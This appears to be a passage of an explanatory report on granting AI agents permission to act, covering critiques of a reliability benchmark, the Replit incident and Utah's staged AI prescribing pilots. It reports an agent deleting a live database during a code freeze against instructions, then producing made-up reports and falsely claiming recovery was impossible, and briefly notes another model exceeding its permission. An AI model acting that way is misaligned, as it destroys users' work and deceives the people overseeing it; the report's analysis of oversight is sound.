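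They also used only one scaffold for each test. They say that others could give quite different results, and plan to try Claude Code and Codex. This limitation may matter more than the choice of tests, because developers can change a scaffold much more easily than a model. On PREreview, a site for public reviews of research, a reviewer of the preprint notes that retries, fallbacks and human checkpoints are the main ways developers make agents more reliable. In AM-Bench, agents' readiness to ask questions depended more on the scaffold than on the model. GPT-5.5's Princeton scores may therefore partly reflect its scaffold.

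The same reviewer objects to weighting every dimension equally, since a bank should care much more about violations than about varying costs. Rabanser and colleagues let developers choose other weights and advise them to look at the individual measures. Looking at the individual measures seems better anyway, since a well-calibrated but erratic agent and a consistent but overconfident one could both score 0.84 overall.

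A more difficult objection is that agents rate their own confidence, and their answers may depend on how the testers phrase the question. Researchers have other methods, such as reading the probabilities inside the model or training a separate program to predict failures. Rabanser and colleagues reply that people who use commercial models usually can't see those probabilities, and that the other methods need extra data or cost more. Their results describe the warning signs that most developers can get, even if better ones exist.

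The safety scores depend on the judgement of GPT-4o, a 2024 model much weaker than many of the agents it assesses. It has to apply the airline's policy correctly to notice that an agent misapplied it. Rabanser and colleagues used a model because there were too many records for people to read, and they list human checks as future work. The most common violation should not need a judge, because a program can compare the refund in the database with the amount the customer paid, much as τ-bench already compares the final database with the answer key.

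Even with a perfect judge, the safety scores would be imprecise because they come from so few runs. GPT-5.5's 6% on the airline tasks means five runs with a violation, and GPT-5.2's 5% means four, which is too small a difference to tell which model is safer. Even if an agent broke no rules in all 78 runs, its true violation rate could still be almost 4%. At that rate, an airline whose agent handles 10,000 conversations a day would face nearly 400 violations.

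## Permission to act: a deleted database and Utah's prescribing pilots

An airline has to decide what its agent may do even though no test can rule out every violation. In July 2025, a programming agent deleted a company's live data, which it had been able to access from the start, and its developer then tightened the limits. Utah instead began with tight limits on AI that prescribes medicine, allowing only listed drugs and requiring a physician to approve every prescription. It plans to reduce the supervision as results come in.

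### A deletion during a code freeze

Replit sells an agent that builds and runs software from requests in plain language. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build an app. Lemkin had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). By Lemkin's account, events then went as follows:

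1. Lemkin declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software.
2. During the freeze, the agent deleted the app's live database.
3. It produced made-up reports and user data, and told Lemkin that recovery was impossible.
4. On 18 July, Lemkin made the deletion public. As SFist (2025) reports, Lemkin's screenshots show the agent calling its action a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and writing that it had "panicked".
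5. A backup turned out to exist, and Lemkin could restore the data from it.

A language model generates an explanation like "panicked" in the same way as any other text, so the word is poor evidence of why the agent deleted the database. The agent was also wrong to say that recovery was impossible. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that returns an app and its database to an earlier checkpoint. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it had no basis for its claim.

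The deletion met at least the first two of Waghmare and Sufi's conditions for undoing an action, because a record of the earlier state existed and the user could restore it. But a user who believes nothing can be recovered may stop looking for a backup. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the app was a demo but held real data, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

### The model's mistakes and Replit's

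The model ran a destructive command that its instructions prohibited and gave a false account of the damage. Replit also made a mistake by giving the agent access to live data. Heise online reports that previews, tests and the finished app shared one database. Users had no mode in which the agent could discuss a plan but not carry it out. The code freeze was therefore only text in the model's context, with no software to enforce it.

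A more obedient model would have made the deletion less likely, but a separate test database would have made it nearly harmless, because the same command would have emptied only a copy. In IMDA's terms, separating the databases reduces the agent's action-space without changing its autonomy.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had started to separate development databases from live ones, and promised a planning mode and easier restoring. Published apps now get their own live database, according to Replit's documentation, but publishing still copies changes to tables and columns from the development database to the live one. If the agent deletes a column during development, the column could disappear from the live app too, unless whoever publishes it notices.

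Requiring confirmation has a similar weakness. To restore a backup, a Replit user has to read a warning and type "restore". This step is useful when the action is rare and the user can understand its consequences. It would be much less useful if the agent wrote the warning, because an agent can get the facts wrong, as Lemkin's did. A confirmation screen should take its facts from the database, for example "this will delete 1,200 customer records", and only a person should be able to confirm the action.

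One incident with a 2025 agent can't show how often newer models would do the same. They still sometimes exceed their permission, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in the office tasks.

### What Utah lets AI prescribe

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax particular state rules for one company for up to a year at a time, with possible extensions, while it gathers evidence. Its first medical pilot lets a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the process:

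1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system reads the label, matches the name and checks a prescription database for a more recent dose or schedule.
3. The AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms and recent changes in health.
4. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines. It then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a physician.

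Like KnowNo, Doctronic's system passes doubtful cases to a person, but without a statistical guarantee. Doctronic calls it "multi-agent", must tell patients that they are dealing with generative AI, and uses a language model to check every conversation for errors. Language models therefore very likely do much of the system's work, though the agreement doesn't name one.

In October 2026, a second company, Nolla Health, began issuing new prescriptions for acne. Its AI picks from preapproved treatments based on facial images and structured clinical data, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). An image classifier with a set of rules would fit that description as well as a language model would, so the acne pilot is better evidence about how to grant permission in stages than about language models as controllers.

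| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI may prescribe | Renewals for 30, 60 or 90 days | First prescriptions and refills for acne |
| Permitted drugs | About 190 common ones | A few creams and gels, such as tretinoin |
| Physician approves each one first | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews each one afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Second stage, covering 500 patients |
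| Physician reviews a sample | 5–10% every month | Some every week |

Neither AI may prescribe controlled substances, such as opioids. The acne system also has to turn away or refer minors, pregnant patients and people with severe acne, and it can't prescribe any pills. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out these limits and describes stricter stages than the ones reported for Nolla. Under these stages, two independent physicians approve every prescription at first. A company can apply to move on only after "hundreds of cases" with at least 95% agreement between AI and physicians. In the final stage, at least 10% of prescriptions are sampled each month.

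Both companies must keep their test systems separate from their live ones, which Replit had not done. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm, which gives the company a reason to be careful even where no physician is checking.

### Results so far

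The official results are limited. About three months after Doctronic's tool went live, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Physicians were still approving every renewal. Where they disagreed with the AI, Doctronic rated the risk as minor-to-moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the system's limits made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages.

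The update doesn't give the number of renewals, and "no serious incidents" is much weaker evidence of safety after 50 cases than after 5,000. The companies' own figures measure how often the AI and clinicians agreed, not how often patients were harmed. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with over 96% of its AI's recommendations. Doctronic's proposal cites a study, co-written by the company's chief executive, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, although the leading diagnosis matched in only 81%.

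In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter of objection. They wanted the renewals stopped and complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the fact. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician still reviewed every refill. This is a good answer for the first stage, but it doesn't address what happens once physicians stop reviewing every refill.

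Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, was more favourable. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that she counts the reviews of the first 250 and next 1,000 patients among the pilot's meaningful safeguards.

### What a run of clean cases can prove

Suppose physicians check $n$ prescriptions and find no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

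$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

| Cases without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures per 10,000 prescriptions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
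| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

These are the worst plausible rates, and the true ones may be far lower. Still, an AI that gets one prescription in 100 wrong has a 37% chance of getting through its first 100 patients without a mistake. A single failure also raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% would then take roughly 4,700 cases.

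The test of 95% agreement is much less strict, since it allows one disagreement in 20. That may be reasonable for acne, because two dermatologists could easily choose different creams for the same patient. To guard against dangerous mistakes, the office also requires that the AI has not missed a single "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that must block the prescription.

But only patients who have such a condition test whether the AI notices it. If 20 of 400 applicants have one, and the AI stops all 20, the upper bound on missed hard stops is about 14%, not the 0.75% that 400 cases would suggest. A company could get better evidence by testing the system on thousands of invented patients with these conditions before the service opens. If an ordinary program applies the rule, engineers can also check the program itself, though that won't catch a patient who gives a false answer.

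### How the count can mislead

The calculation assumes that past cases resemble future ones. Doctronic's original plan required 250 patients for a list of about 190 drugs, or little more than one patient per drug. If most of those patients wanted blood-pressure pills, the AI could have moved to the next stage after handling almost no prescriptions for blood thinners. The office now requires 250 filled prescriptions for each group of drugs. It also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. These changes are an improvement, but a group could still reach 250 with very few prescriptions for its rarer drugs.

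Errors can also be correlated. If the AI misreads one manufacturer's label, it may make the same mistake for every patient with that label, and 250 patients who happen to use other brands won't reveal the problem.

If reviewers catch only a share $d$ of the failures, the bound becomes $3/(dn)$. If they catch half, 500 apparently clean cases rule out only rates above 1.2%, the same as 250 cases with perfect reviewers. A second physician helps if the first one was tired or hurried, but not if both lack the same fact. For example, a patient who asks for more lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, may report normal readings that are out of date. Doctronic's AI can't measure blood pressure, as a comment in Drug Topics (2026) points out, and neither can a physician who reads the conversation afterwards, so the two would agree and could both be wrong.

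The commenter adds that a pharmacist can take the measurement. Access to the patient's health records might also help, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether to require it for the pilot. The memorandum compares the AI with ordinary practice, where clinicians also renew prescriptions on incomplete information. That comparison is fair to the AI, but agreement between two reviewers is no stronger as evidence if both are still poorly informed.

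Changing the model can invalidate the evidence gathered on the old one. Doctronic proposes to update its system regularly and use clinical outcomes in training, but the published protocol doesn't restart the count when the system changes. Newer models are usually better overall, but they can get worse at particular tasks, as Claude Opus 4.7 did at steering a robot around invisible walls. Replaying old cases on the new version should catch many of these declines, but a company can't fully replay a conversation because the new version may ask the patient different questions.

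Once physicians review only a sample, rare failures also take longer to find. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 renewals a month and gets one of them badly wrong. Reviewers would find such a case about once every 10 months with a random 10% sample, and about once every 20 months with a 5% sample. Pharmacists can also send any renewal to a physician. In the acne pilot, a severe injury has to be reported to regulators within 24 hours and puts every prescription back under human review, but this only happens if someone connects the injury with the prescription.

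### How much evidence for how much harm

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that the evidence it requires "rises with the risk", and that it is less willing to test uses that could cause severe or hard-to-undo harm. The $3/n$ rule gives rough numbers for this. If a wrong acne cream mostly causes a rash that clears up when the patient stops using it, a failure rate of 1% may be tolerable, and 300 clean cases would support it. Doctronic's list also includes apixaban, a blood thinner, where a wrong renewal could contribute to a fatal bleed. If the state would accept a wrong renewal no more than once in 10,000, it would need 30,000 clean cases, which is 120 times the number each group of drugs needs to move to the second stage.

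(An average like Princeton's safety score could let many harmless acne prescriptions make up for one bleed, so each kind of harm needs its own limit.)

Failing to renew a blood thinner can kill too, because a patient who runs out may have a stroke. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, company co-founder Matt Pavelle puts preventable US deaths from patients not taking their medication at 125,000 a year. Pavelle has a commercial interest, and no published result shows how many of those deaths faster renewals would prevent. Still, demanding 30,000 perfect cases from the AI makes little sense if physicians make more mistakes than that, or if patients would otherwise get no renewal at all. To settle the question, the state would have to compare the AI's patients with similar patients under ordinary care, and count missed doses as well as wrong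 ones.

Human review can replace some of this evidence if it happens before the AI acts. If physicians catch nine out of ten of the AI's mistakes before they reach patients, the AI can be wrong ten times as often as it could without review and cause the same harm. The state would have to measure that catch rate. It could, for example, put known mistakes into the physicians' queue and count how many they find, which would also show whether their attention fades after hundreds of correct prescriptions.

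A review the next day is soon enough to replace an acne cream before it does much damage, but too late if a pill has already caused a bleed. A draft law that Utah published in November 2026 also distinguishes between review before and after a system acts. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a review would count as meaningful only if a licensed provider assesses the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches them. Systems that act first under an approved written protocol would be classed separately as "directive", which seems to fit the later stages of both pilots.

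Some limits work without counting cases. If the pharmacy connection rejects every drug that isn't on the list, the acne AI can't prescribe isotretinoin, a pill that can cause severe birth defects, however badly the model fails. Giving the agent an account without permission to delete live data would have protected Lemkin's database in the same way from the first day. But a list of permitted drugs can't determine whether a particular patient should have one of them, so the state still needs the cases to assess that decision.
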